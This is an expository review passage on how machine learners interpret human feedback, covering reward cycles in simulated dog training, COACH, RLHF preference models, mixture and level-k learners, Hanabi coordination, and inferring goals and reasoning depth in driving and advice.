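One lap earns the dog as much reward as going into the house, and it can then walk another. A reward-maximizing learner therefore keeps circling unless it discounts later rewards steeply, by more than about 17% per step. At a 10% discount, going in is worth 1 and circling forever is worth about 2.1. Harsher punishment may not help, because a shock for entering the garden would still leave a net reward of 0.5 per lap. The surest remedy is to praise the steps along the path less.

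Each piece of feedback in this example is a correct comment on the step before it. An action-signaling learner would conclude that stepping into the garden is wrong and go into the house. The loop is a positive reward cycle, a series of steps that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain. Ho, Cushman and colleagues prove in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) that if such a cycle yields more reward than the behavior the teacher wants, and the teacher's feedback stays the same, a reward-maximizing learner will not end up with that behavior.

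### Teachers who keep praising

In the first experiment, 39 people each gave feedback to 24 different dogs. Each dog took one step, and together the steps covered every possible move on the grid. The researchers had chosen one loop in advance, a six-step route that passed through two garden tiles and returned to the start. The feedback for this loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. When asked, 35 of them judged that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, so most thought the praise would outweigh the scoldings for the dog.

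In the 2019 analysis, one group of 15 people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could earn praise from them by pacing back and forth. Ho and colleagues tested another 80 people, half with a scale of purely physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half with purely verbal feedback. Reward cycles were about equally common with physical and verbal feedback (36 and 35 out of 40).

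To test whether teachers stop creating these cycles once the dog has learned the task, the researchers asked 37 people to train one dog over eight days. The dog was programmed to improve and then, on the last day, to walk the six-step loop. Praise for correct steps had shrunk by then, but the loop still earned +0.67 on average. When another 41 people saw seven days of perfect behavior before the loop, it earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. So people reduce their praise slowly, and even the second group still praised the correct steps along the path.

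The dogs in these experiments did not really learn. In three further experiments, each with 180 people, participants spent ten days training an algorithm that did. Four of the six algorithms were reward-maximizing and two were action-signaling. People taught all of them to stay on the path, but only the action-signaling learners consistently went on into the house. The others exploited the praise they received along the way. Their teachers could see this, yet reduced that praise no more than the teachers of action-signaling learners did. In one experiment, they gave slightly more praise to the reward-maximizing learners that planned ahead, which were better at exploiting it. The pattern was similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old whom participants had to keep off a white carpet.

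Participants knew that the dogs and the child were not real, and none of them trained anything described as a robot. Their way of teaching may still make sense outside the experiment, because Ho and colleagues consider it likely that real children and dogs can interpret praise as a comment. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that adults likewise infer what a punisher means to communicate, and expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

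### Teaching a learner who isn't there

Milli and Dragan's theorem assumes that teaching is an improving response, so a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal human. The reward-maximizing dog corresponds to the literal robot because it takes each reward at face value. The literal human corresponds to someone who sets rewards as incentives rather than comments. Ho and colleagues simulated such a person, who punished steps into the garden or backward along the path and gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path. They also simulated a person who used rewards to comment on each step.

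| Simulated feedback | Reward-maximizing learners | Action-signaling learners |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Learn the whole task | Learn the whole task |
| Comments | Mostly fail | Learn the whole task |

The reward-maximizing learners did worse with the person who was trying to communicate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption fails here. People's feedback would suit a dog that tries to work out what they mean, but the dog they are teaching only tries to maximize reward.

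The two mismatched pairs also rank in the opposite order from the theorem. Action-signaling learners, which interpret feedback as a message, could handle incentives, but reward-maximizing learners could not handle messages. Incentives do not always give an action-signaling learner enough information, however. If the teacher reacts only when the dog enters the house or the garden, the learner cannot work out which way to go along the path. Still, a designer who knows that most people mean feedback as a message has good reason not to build a machine that treats it as a payoff.

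### Changing the machine

Several earlier algorithms treated feedback as a comment. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) introduced two that account for the trainer's strategy, such as whether the trainer also uses silence to convey something. But a comment can depend on the learner's recent behavior as well as on the step itself.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds, each participant's dog either walked straight through the green tiles, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback for its first step in that round was +9.8 from people whose dog had walked through the green tiles,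 −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been taking the shortest one. On average, people praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and criticized it when it did not. The paper does not report the number of participants.

They propose that feedback resembles the advantage of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

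where Q is again the total reward expected after action a in situation s, and V is what the learner can expect if it behaves as it usually does. As an invented example, suppose the shortest safe route is worth 10, the roundabout one 6 and the route through the green tiles 2. The advantage of the roundabout route is then 4 for a dog that usually crosses the green tiles, 0 for one that usually takes the roundabout route, and −4 for one that usually takes the shortest. This explains why people stop praising what a learner already does well. It doesn't fit the middle group, though, who punished a dog for carrying on as before when the formula predicts no feedback. Their feedback was not reliably different from that of the people whose dog had got worse.

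Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f as an estimate of the advantage. After each action it adjusts the parameters θ that control the learner's behavior:

Δθ = η f ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, η sets the speed of learning, and ∇ gives the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest. Praise makes the last action more likely in that situation, and punishment makes it less likely. In this basic form, the learner doesn't add up praise it might receive later, so a lap through the garden has no value of its own.

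One of the researchers used a version of COACH to train a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviors, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. An older algorithm, TAMER, learned only the three simplest. TAMER treats feedback as an example of how much reward an action deserves, so praise can make the robot stop doing what was praised. In one test, the trainer gave many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then rewarded it once, and it moved forward, because a single reward was less than the value it had learned for staying.

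The trainer knew how COACH worked, so this test doesn't show how well it would do with ordinary users. Someone who praises every step onto the path, including steps away from the house, could still mislead it, because that praise doesn't match the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can perform poorly even when the feedback is the advantage, and also when it is the reward or a signal of whether the action was right. They proved that a modified version converges with all three types of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

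### Changing the person

A designer can also keep the machine's assumption and help people behave in line with it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with people who compared pairs of short routes for a delivery van. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, infers a reward function from such comparisons. The van lost points for each move, gained one point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

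Most algorithms assume that people prefer the route with the higher score so far (the partial return). An alternative assumption is that people prefer the route with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. A route on which a van picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may have a higher partial return but also more regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other, each compared with an unsteered control group. First, they displayed each route's partial return or regret. This requires already knowing the reward function, so it can only show that people can be influenced. Second, they taught people to calculate the quantity and let them practice, either on the delivery task itself or before they moved to a new task with spaceships. Third, they replaced the question "Which path do you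 prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
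| Training, new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four changes for partial return were statistically significant, but for regret only the first two were. People already leaned towards regret without any help, which left less room for improvement. Those who learned to calculate regret and then switched to the spaceships also reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned partial return.

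The researchers tested the displays on about 40 people per group, but the other methods on only nine or ten. They also excluded many participants who misunderstood the task or did not pay attention, including 33 of the 60 in the test of the questions. The results for training and rewording therefore come from a few attentive people, each of whom judged about 50 pairs.

When people's choices fitted the rule more closely, the algorithm usually inferred better reward functions, but not always. After training on partial return in the same task, people's choices fitted the rule much better, yet the reward functions inferred from them led to good driving less often than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of partial return, which can leave several reward functions equally consistent with the choices. Training on regret before the spaceship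 task improved the inferred rewards without improving the fit. Milli and Dragan's distinction between predicting behavior and inferring goals therefore matters even when the designer improves the fit by training the person.

Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be easier to teach. This is plausible, because people can only adapt their lessons to a robot if they can predict how it will respond. But treating praise as a payoff is also a simple rule, and people failed to adapt to it in ten days of training. They succeeded with the learners that interpreted praise as it was meant. Ho and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of learner they had, though. Their simulated trainer shows that incentives can work within the same ten days, so participants might have succeeded if they had simply been told to withhold praise until the dog reached the house and to punish backward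 steps.

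## Finding a hidden word: a learner that hedges between two kinds of teacher

Most of the machines described so far made one fixed assumption about the person and did badly when it was false. A designer can instead give a machine both assumptions and have it infer from the person's behavior which one fits better. Such a mixture model did not help Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot on the colored tiles, but it worked well in a task from *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2019).

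In this task, a person has a target word in mind, and a program tries to find it by asking whether other words are relevant to it. The program updates its beliefs after each yes or no answer. To choose the next word, it draws one possible target profile at random from its current beliefs and asks about the word that would be most relevant if that profile were correct.

A naive teacher, the literal human of this task, answers truthfully but with some noise. Let x be a list of numbers that describes a word's meaning, and θ the list of weights that the learner has to infer. The probability of a yes is

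P_naive(yes | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x·θ))

In the simulations, the score x·θ equals 8c − 4, where c is the similarity between the word and the target, from −1 to 1. A naive teacher therefore says yes 98% of the time to the target, half the time to a word with c = 0.5, and less than 2% of the time to an unrelated word with c = 0.

A planning teacher, the pedagogic human, chooses an answer for its effect on the next question. For each answer y, let V(y) be the average score of the words that a literal learner might ask about next. Then

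P_planning(y | θ) ∝ exp(β V(y))

Peltola and colleagues set β to 20, so if saying yes raises the average score of the next word by 0.1, the planner says yes 88% of the time. The current word's relevance doesn't appear in the formula, because the learner has already asked about it.

A planner may therefore give a false answer. In one example, the learner chooses among ten options in a row, with a low peak of relevance towards one end and a higher peak towards the other. It first asks about the sixth option, which has a 6% chance of being relevant. A naive teacher would almost certainly say no, but the planner says yes because this makes the learner more likely to ask next about something near the higher peak.

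The mixture learner allows for both kinds of answer:

P(y | θ, α) = (1 − α) P_naive(y | θ) + α P_planning(y | θ)

Here α is the probability that an answer comes from planning. The learner starts with a uniform prior on α (every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely) and updates its joint distribution over α and θ after each answer.

### Settling a choice in one question

Peltola and colleagues use an example with two unrelated options, one better than the other, to show the benefit of expecting a planner. A perfect planner says yes to the better option and no to the worse one. A learner that expects this can identify the better option from a single answer about either, while a literal learner has to ask about both several times.

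In an invented example, a naive teacher says yes to the better of two words 60% of the time and to the worse one 40% of the time. The learner knows these percentages but not which word is better. Each answer changes a literal learner's odds by a factor of only 1.5. To be 99% sure, it needs 12 more answers favoring one word than favoring the other, which takes about 59 questions on average with a naive teacher. A perfect planner's answers all favor the same word, but the literal learner would still need 12 of them.

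A pragmatic learner that expects a perfect planner is certain after one answer. If the teacher is actually naive, it will be wrong 40% of the time. The mixture learner falls between the two:

| Answers so far, all agreeing | Literal | Mixture | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | 100% |

After three answers that agree, the mixture learner's average estimate of α has risen from 0.5 to 0.61. If the second answer instead contradicts the first, its belief about the words returns to 50% and its estimate of α falls to 0.36. The pragmatic learner can't interpret a contradiction because its model gives contradictions zero probability.

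### Six pairs of teacher and learner

Peltola and colleagues simulated both teachers with all three learners. In each of 100 replications, they drew 100 words at random from a set of 10,000 and made one of them the target. The learner then had 30 steps to find relevant words. The researchers measured the total relevance of the words it asked about, and how often it ranked a random pair of words in the right order. They plotted the results as curves, which showed the following pattern:

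| Teacher | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner | Mixture learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Baseline | Markedly worse than baseline | Close to baseline |
| Planning | Markedly better than baseline | Best, by a further marked gain | Close to the best |

The four pairs that didn't include the mixture learner finished in the order that Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts. The mixture learner avoided most of the harm of wrongly expecting the teacher to plan, and still gained most of the benefit when the teacher did plan.

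The results were similar when the options were wines or plant leaves instead of words. In a version of the word task with more relevant words, a planning teacher helped the literal learner less, because even naive answers were quite informative. Performance also fell markedly when the planner made many more mistakes, with β at 5 instead of 20.

Some planners looked more than one step ahead. With 100 words to ask about, there are 100 million possible sequences of four further questions to consider for each answer, so Peltola and colleagues averaged the possible next words into a single imaginary word at each step. Teachers who planned three or four steps ahead did markedly better than those who planned one step, when the learner expected this. But the comparison of all six pairs used only one-step planners. It also suited the mixture learner, because every teacher followed one of the learner's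 two models exactly, with the same β that the learner assumed.

### Ten people and twenty words

Peltola and colleagues then tested the learner with ten university students and researchers. Each participant played with 20 target words and answered up to 15 questions per word, once with the mixture learner and once with the literal learner. The team varied the order and did not tell participants which learner they were playing with. The mixture learner asked about more relevant words, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions (p < .01).

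The study shows that hedging can beat the literal assumption with real people, but it did not include a purely pragmatic learner, so it doesn't show whether the hedge was necessary. A pragmatic learner might have done just as well if participants were mostly planning, but much worse if they were often naive. The researchers probably encouraged planning by asking participants to help the system find the word as quickly as possible and offering an extra cinema ticket for doing so.

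People may also have looked like planners without thinking ahead. In the game of "hot or cold", a player says "warmer" when a guess is better than the last one, even if still far from the target. Someone who answered this way would say yes to a poor word after a worse one. This is a mistake under the naive model, but the planning model might predict it, because a yes keeps the learner searching in a better area. The mixture learner could then do better simply because it allows for relative judgments.

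A later study with some of the same researchers provides better evidence that people can plan their answers. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) asked 21 people to help an algorithm find the highest point of a curve that only they could see. The algorithm repeatedly picked a position and prompted them for the curve's height there. Participants could give any height they liked, and their answers were off by an average of 19.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the largest distortion the screen allowed.

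The algorithm found high points significantly faster with these distorted answers than with true ones. An exaggerated height could, for example, stop it from settling on a lower peak and send it to an unexplored part of the curve. The algorithm took every answer literally, so people improved a literal learner's performance by teaching, as Milli and Dragan's theorem assumes they do.

However, participants could see the algorithm's current estimate of the curve and how uncertain it was. In a small pilot without this display, they were much less able to steer the algorithm. Participants in the word study saw only the questions, so they may have planned less or planned badly.

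### Hedging on the lawn

The lawn example shows how much a mixture can gain from a single observation. Suppose a share s of people are pedagogic and the robot knows s. Everyone takes the pavement if the grass is off limits, and a share (1 − s)/2 of people still do if it is fine. With even odds beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(off limits | pavement) = 1 / (1 + (1 − s)/2) = 2 / (3 − s)

This is the literal robot's 2/3 when nobody teaches and the pragmatic robot's certainty when everybody does. At s = 0.6, it is 5/6. The robot then loses (1/6)² when the grass is off limits, which is half the time. It loses (5/6)² when the grass is fine but the person takes the pavement anyway, which happens 10% of the time:

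0.5 × 1/36 + 0.1 × 25/36 = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

Hedging therefore removes about a sixth of the 0.1 that the literal and pragmatic robots each lose at this break-even share.

A designer will rarely know the true share. Suppose the robot always assumes that half of all people teach, so that it is 80% sure the grass is off limits after seeing someone on the pavement. Its average loss is 0.18 − 0.16s:

| Share of people who teach | Literal | Pragmatic | Assumes half teach |
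|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.180 |
| 30% | 0.133 | 0.175 | 0.132 |
| 60% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.084 |
| 100% | 0.056 | 0 | 0.020 |

This robot does better than both of the others when between 27% and 78% of people teach. When 60% teach, its wrong guess about that share lowers its performance by less than 0.001. It does slightly worse than the literal robot if nobody teaches, but a designer who thinks a fair number of people teach, without knowing how many, has good reason to choose the hedging robot.

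### Why the same repair failed on the tiles

Milli and Dragan's robot used the same α for everyone, whereas the word learner adjusts α as it goes and gets 15 or 30 answers from the same person. It also chooses its own questions, so if it misinterprets an answer, it can ask about the words it now favors and find out they are wrong. The robot on the tiles could only watch the route the person took.

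Mixing the two models helps a learner only with the kinds of people those models describe. The simulated word teachers all belonged to one of the two kinds, but Milli and Dragan concluded that real people in the tile task differed from both models in some unknown way. If both models are wrong in the same respect, mixing them does not correct the error.

The mixture did help in the word study, which also used real people (ten participants). The two results do not contradict each other, because Peltola and colleagues compared the mixture with a literal learner, while Milli and Dragan were trying to improve a pragmatic one.

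The tile and word tasks also used different measures of success. On the tiles, being wrong about one color counted as much as being wrong about all three. The word learner earned credit for every relevant word it asked about. In the simulations, a word with a similarity of 0.9 to the target was worth almost as much as the target (0.96 against 0.98). A learner that infers roughly the right meaning can therefore score well even if it could not have picked the exact target from a list.

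### Training with several levels at once

Peltola and colleagues wrote their two models of the teacher by hand. For more complicated tasks, researchers can instead train a program with simulated partners that reason at different levels. They have often used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a perfect score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give only a limited number of hints, so it helps to work out why a partner chose each one.

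Two programs that train together can develop private signals that no other player understands. Reasoning in levels should prevent this, because the lowest level plays at random, so its moves carry no hidden message. But Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reported in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that neither level-k reasoning nor a cognitive hierarchy had produced programs that could play well with unfamiliar partners.

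Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, got much better results by training all the levels at the same time. When they trained one level after another, the level-5 player averaged 22.8 points with the level-4 player it had trained with, but only 17.0 with level-4 players from other training runs, because it had learned the quirks of one finished partner. When all the levels trained together, each player's partner kept changing, so there were no fixed quirks to learn, and the two averages rose to 23.5 and 23.2.

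They also trained a final player as a best response to all the levels at once, with extra weight on the top two. This player hedges like the mixture learner, but it learns to do so by practice instead of calculating with Bayes' rule. The table gives average scores with players from other training runs of the same method, and with a program the researchers trained to imitate people, using about 209,000 human games.

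| Player | Other training runs | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5, levels trained in turn | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Level 5, levels trained together | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, trained together | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| Best response to all levels | 23.3 | 16.6 |

With the human-like partner, training the levels together added 2.8 points, and hedging added only another 0.7. The cognitive hierarchy also trained with a mixture of levels, but did worse than a player that expected only the level just below. Cui and colleagues attribute this to its training mostly with the lower levels, which play badly and respond less reliably to hints. So a hedge can do worse than a single assumption if it gives too much weight to unlikely partners.

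Adding more training partners is not enough either. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested several training methods in Hanabi by pairing the trained players with new programs that imitate people. A player trained with 144 partners at various stages of skill averaged 14.0 points in the two-player game. A player trained with off-belief learning, which suppresses arbitrary signals and uses no human data, averaged 21.0. They did not test Cui and colleagues' method.

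In later work, *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trained a player with a more varied set of partners. Some stick to one convention, and others can adapt to several, but not all. The player has to find out which kind it has met, and then either follow or lead. In one test, two players repeatedly chose among options and scored when their choices matched, with some options worth more than others. With adaptable partners, the new player earned 75% of the best possible score, against 59% for a version of Cui and colleagues' method. But preparing for many kinds of partner made it worse at playing with a copy of itself, where it earned only 60%, against 92% for the version of Cui and colleagues' method.

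These partners were all simulated, but a similar test in *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) included 25 people. The researchers trained simulated partners to adapt to partners whose behavior was fixed, then trained a robot with the adaptable partners. In a cooking game where the team had to settle on one of three recipes without talking, people succeeded more often with this robot than with robots trained by earlier methods.

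*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built on language models coordinate worse when they reason to different depths. A learner that is unsure how its partner reasons can hedge by choosing an action that works either way. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can give up 5 points to reveal the animal, or switch on a light as a signal without losing any points.

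Revealing the animal guarantees 5 points. If the second player always guesses, using the light is better only if they have more than a 75% chance of interpreting it correctly. The players have not agreed on a code. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each described its choice as the usual or natural one. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 75% of the time at first, but only about 5% of the time after the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself. More capable models were not reliably better, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. When Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short statement of general principles for coordination, the agents consistently took the guaranteed 5 points.

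## Driving and spoken instructions: inferring a person's depth of reasoning along with the goal

The learner in the hidden-word game estimated how often its teacher was planning while it searched for the word. The same method extends to any number of depths of reasoning, and to people who reason about others without teaching them anything. The robot considers every pair of a reward function r and a depth k, and gives each pair a probability b(r, k). When the person takes action a in situation s, Bayes' rule updates all the pairs at once:

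b′(r, k) ∝ P(a | s, r, k) b(r, k)

Here P(a | s, r, k) is the probability that someone who wants r and reasons to depth k would take action a. To work out what the person wants, the robot takes each reward function and adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.

*Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) derives this rule for a robot that doesn't know how a person teaches, with teaching strategy replacing depth of reasoning. A robot that assumes a single strategy uses the same rule but starts with all its probability on that strategy. A robot with a fixed mixture averages over the strategies but never revises their weights.

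### Reckless, or thinking ahead

Suppose a robot car watches a driver pull into a narrow gap in front of another car. A driver at depth one expects the other car to carry on regardless, while a driver at depth two expects it to make room. The robot also considers two goals, those of an ordinary driver and those of a reckless one. In this invented example, drivers pull in this often:

| | Depth one | Depth two |
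|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 90% |
| Reckless | 90% | 90% |

The robot starts with a 10% probability that the driver is reckless and treats the two depths as equally likely. After it sees the driver pull in, the probability of an ordinary driver at depth two rises from 45% to 75%, and the other three combinations of driver type and depth end up at about 8% each. The probability that the driver is reckless is therefore 17%. If the robot had assumed that everyone is at depth one, that probability would have been 50%, because an ordinary driver at depth one rarely pulls in. If it had assumed depth two, the probability would have stayed at 10%.

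After ten merges, the robot can rule out an ordinary driver at depth one, but the other three pairs of driver type and depth predict every merge equally well. Watching more merges doesn't help the robot distinguish between them, so the chance that the driver is reckless stays at 18%.

The robot needs a situation where the driver's depth of reasoning makes no difference. Suppose that after the first merge, the driver comes to a parked car with little room to pass. A parked car can't make room, so at either depth reckless drivers squeeze through 90% of the time and ordinary drivers 10%. The chance that the driver is reckless falls to 2% if the driver stops and rises to 64% if the driver squeezes through.

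The problem is much worse for a robot that makes no assumptions about how people choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that such a robot cannot infer a reward function from behavior alone, because for any reward function there is some way of planning that would produce the same behavior. For example, a person who plans perfectly for one goal acts exactly like a person who has the opposite goal and plans as badly as possible for it. A robot that wrongly settled on the second explanation would aim for the worst possible outcome. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) points out that this can happen even if the robot assumes that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. The paper therefore adds a weaker version of the usual assumption that people are noisily rational.

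A short list of depths also excludes people who try to fail, as long as people at every depth pursue their goals. But it doesn't prevent the confusion at the merge, and a person's depth can stay hidden even when the robot knows their goal. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two players who divide a pile of items and get what they claim only if their claims are compatible. A level-0 player claims some of the items. A level-1 player expects this and claims the rest. A level-2 player expects the level-1 claim, and so claims the same items as the level-0 player.

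### Who gives way at a merge

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, inferred goals and depths from recordings of real traffic. They use what economists call a quantal level-k model. A level-0 driver maximizes immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary objects. A level-k driver assumes that the other driver is at level k − 1, plans ahead on that basis and chooses noisily:

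P(a | s, k) ∝ exp(λ Qₖ(s, a))

Qₖ(s, a) = E[r(s) + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)]

The parameter λ has the same role as β in the noisily rational rule. E averages over what a driver at level k − 1 might do, and the maximum is over the driver's own next action a′. The reward r is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety, and the program has to learn the weights for each of the two drivers.

The program starts from random weights and works out how drivers at each level would behave if those weights were correct. For each recorded merge, it then gives every level the same probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each half-second of driving. Finally, it adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more likely, counting each level in proportion to its probability, and repeats the process with the new weights. This produces a probability for each level a driver might have,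 but only a single best guess at the weights. Unlike the robot in the invented example, the program can't report that two quite different explanations fit equally well.

Tian and colleagues trained the program on 30 recorded merges, in which one car had to move into a lane that another was using. They compared it with two earlier methods. One assumed that everyone is at level one. The other fixed in advance which driver leads and which follows, and assumed that each already knows the other's path. The researchers then used each method to recreate 15 new merges:

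| Method | Average distance from the real paths | Correct decisions about whether to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level one | 17.38 | 73% |
| Fixed leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

The percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 of the 15 merges, so the lead over the level-one method is about three merges. In one of the recreated merges, the level-one method made both drivers wait for each other until the approaching end of the lane forced one to move.

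The learned weights show how a wrong assumption about depth of reasoning can distort the inferred goal. When the program inferred the levels, its weights for the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while its weights for the driver with the right of way put more weight on progress and comfort. The level-one method gave most of the weight to safety and comfort for both drivers. With fixed roles, the weights for the driver with the right of way depended on the random starting point, with some runs emphasizing safety and others progress.

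Tian and colleagues find their own weights more plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. But nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, and Milli and Dragan showed that a model that predicts behavior well can still be wrong about goals. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones for simulated drivers, whose weights the researchers had chosen, but that test was much easier because the simulated drivers followed the program's model exactly. The model also keeps each driver's level fixed throughout a merge, although the researchers noticed that real drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level at the start.

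None of these drivers was teaching. Each wanted to get through the merge and considered the other only as a possible obstacle. The study therefore gives evidence that a program can estimate how deeply people reason about each other, but not that it can recognize when someone is teaching.

### Sorting screws

Losey and O'Malley simulated people who do teach. A robot has to sort ten screws into short and long ones without knowing where the boundary lies. In each round, the person points out one short screw. Some people purposely choose the longest short screw, with some noise, so the robot can infer that the boundary lies just above it. Others choose a short screw more or less at random, so the boundary could be anywhere above it.

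The researchers simulated 100,000 people, half of each kind. A robot that updated its beliefs about the boundary and the person together made fewer mistakes than robots that assumed one kind of person. After the first round, it did exactly as well as a robot that always treated the two kinds as equally likely, because neither had yet learned anything about the person. In later rounds, it made fewer mistakes than that robot too.

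The advantage of updating both beliefs was clearest when the robots started with the wrong proportions. If 90% of people chose purposely but the robots believed that only half did, the robot with the fixed mixture did worse than one that assumed everyone chose purposely. The robot that updated both beliefs eventually did about as well as one that knew each person's strategy from the start. However, every simulated person followed one of the robot's two models and never changed strategy.

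With real people, a robot would have to tell teaching apart from behavior it hasn't modeled. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that people judge a movement to be communicative when it is unlikely to serve any goal in the outside world, especially if it is repetitive. The people who walked back and forth over the colored tiles to show that the tiles were safe moved this way. A robot could use the same cue, but only if it can rule out unusual goals, such as enjoying the walk.

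### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, infer from what a person says both what the person values and how many of the listener's future choices the advice is meant to serve. In their setup, a guide advises a tourist about mushrooms, which come in nine combinations of three colors and three textures. Each color or texture adds between −2 and +2 to a mushroom's value. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "spotted is worth +1".

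The tourist picks one mushroom from a patch of three that the guide can see, and may then visit other patches alone. If the tourist visits H patches in total, the value of a piece of advice is

U = (1/H) × present + (1 − 1/H) × future

where "present" is the reward the tourist can expect in the first patch and "future" is the average over all possible patches. The guide chooses advice noisily by U. At H = 1 an instruction is usually best, because it can always single out the best mushroom in view. For longer trips a description is better, because it helps in every patch.

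A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is available and otherwise picks at random. After a description, it rules out every reward function that doesn't match. A pragmatic listener instead asks which reward functions r would have led the guide to give the advice u. If it doesn't know H, it considers several values:

P(r | u) ∝ Σ P(u | r, H) P(H) P(r)

The sum runs over the values of H. The kind of advice is a clue, since an instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of the patch in view, while a description suggests a longer trip.

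Sumers and colleagues tested these listeners on advice from 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing from menus. The tourists visited one, two or four patches. The table gives the average reward each listener would earn in future patches. A perfect listener would earn 1.75.

| Listener | Future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes four patches | 0.91 |
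| Pragmatic, knows the true number | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number | 0.94 |

The listener that inferred the number of patches did slightly but significantly better than the one that knew it. People did not adjust their advice to the length of the trip exactly as the model predicts, so the true number was not always the best guide to what they meant. When the listeners also learned from experience, the one that knew the number did better. Over 25 choices, it fell 9.4 points short of the best possible total, compared with 9.6 for the one that inferred the number, 10.2 for the literal listener and 12.1 for a learner with no advice.

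The overall gain from pragmatic interpretation hides opposite results for the two kinds of advice:

| Advice | Number | Average change in future reward |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,203 | +0.42 |
| Descriptions | 1,569 | −0.07 |

A given mushroom appears in only a third of all possible patches, so a literal listener told to pick it must choose at random in the other two thirds. A pragmatic listener works out which colors and textures would make the instruction a good one, and can apply this to mushrooms the guide never mentioned.

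Descriptions already give the listener general information, and here the pragmatic listener's model of the guide was wrong. It assumed that the guide cared only about the tourist's reward and so might exaggerate, for example by calling spotted mushrooms +2 when they are worth +1, if that led to better choices. Real people almost always told the truth. When they said "spotted is worth +1", the pragmatic listener still considered +2 quite likely, while the literal listener correctly believed them.

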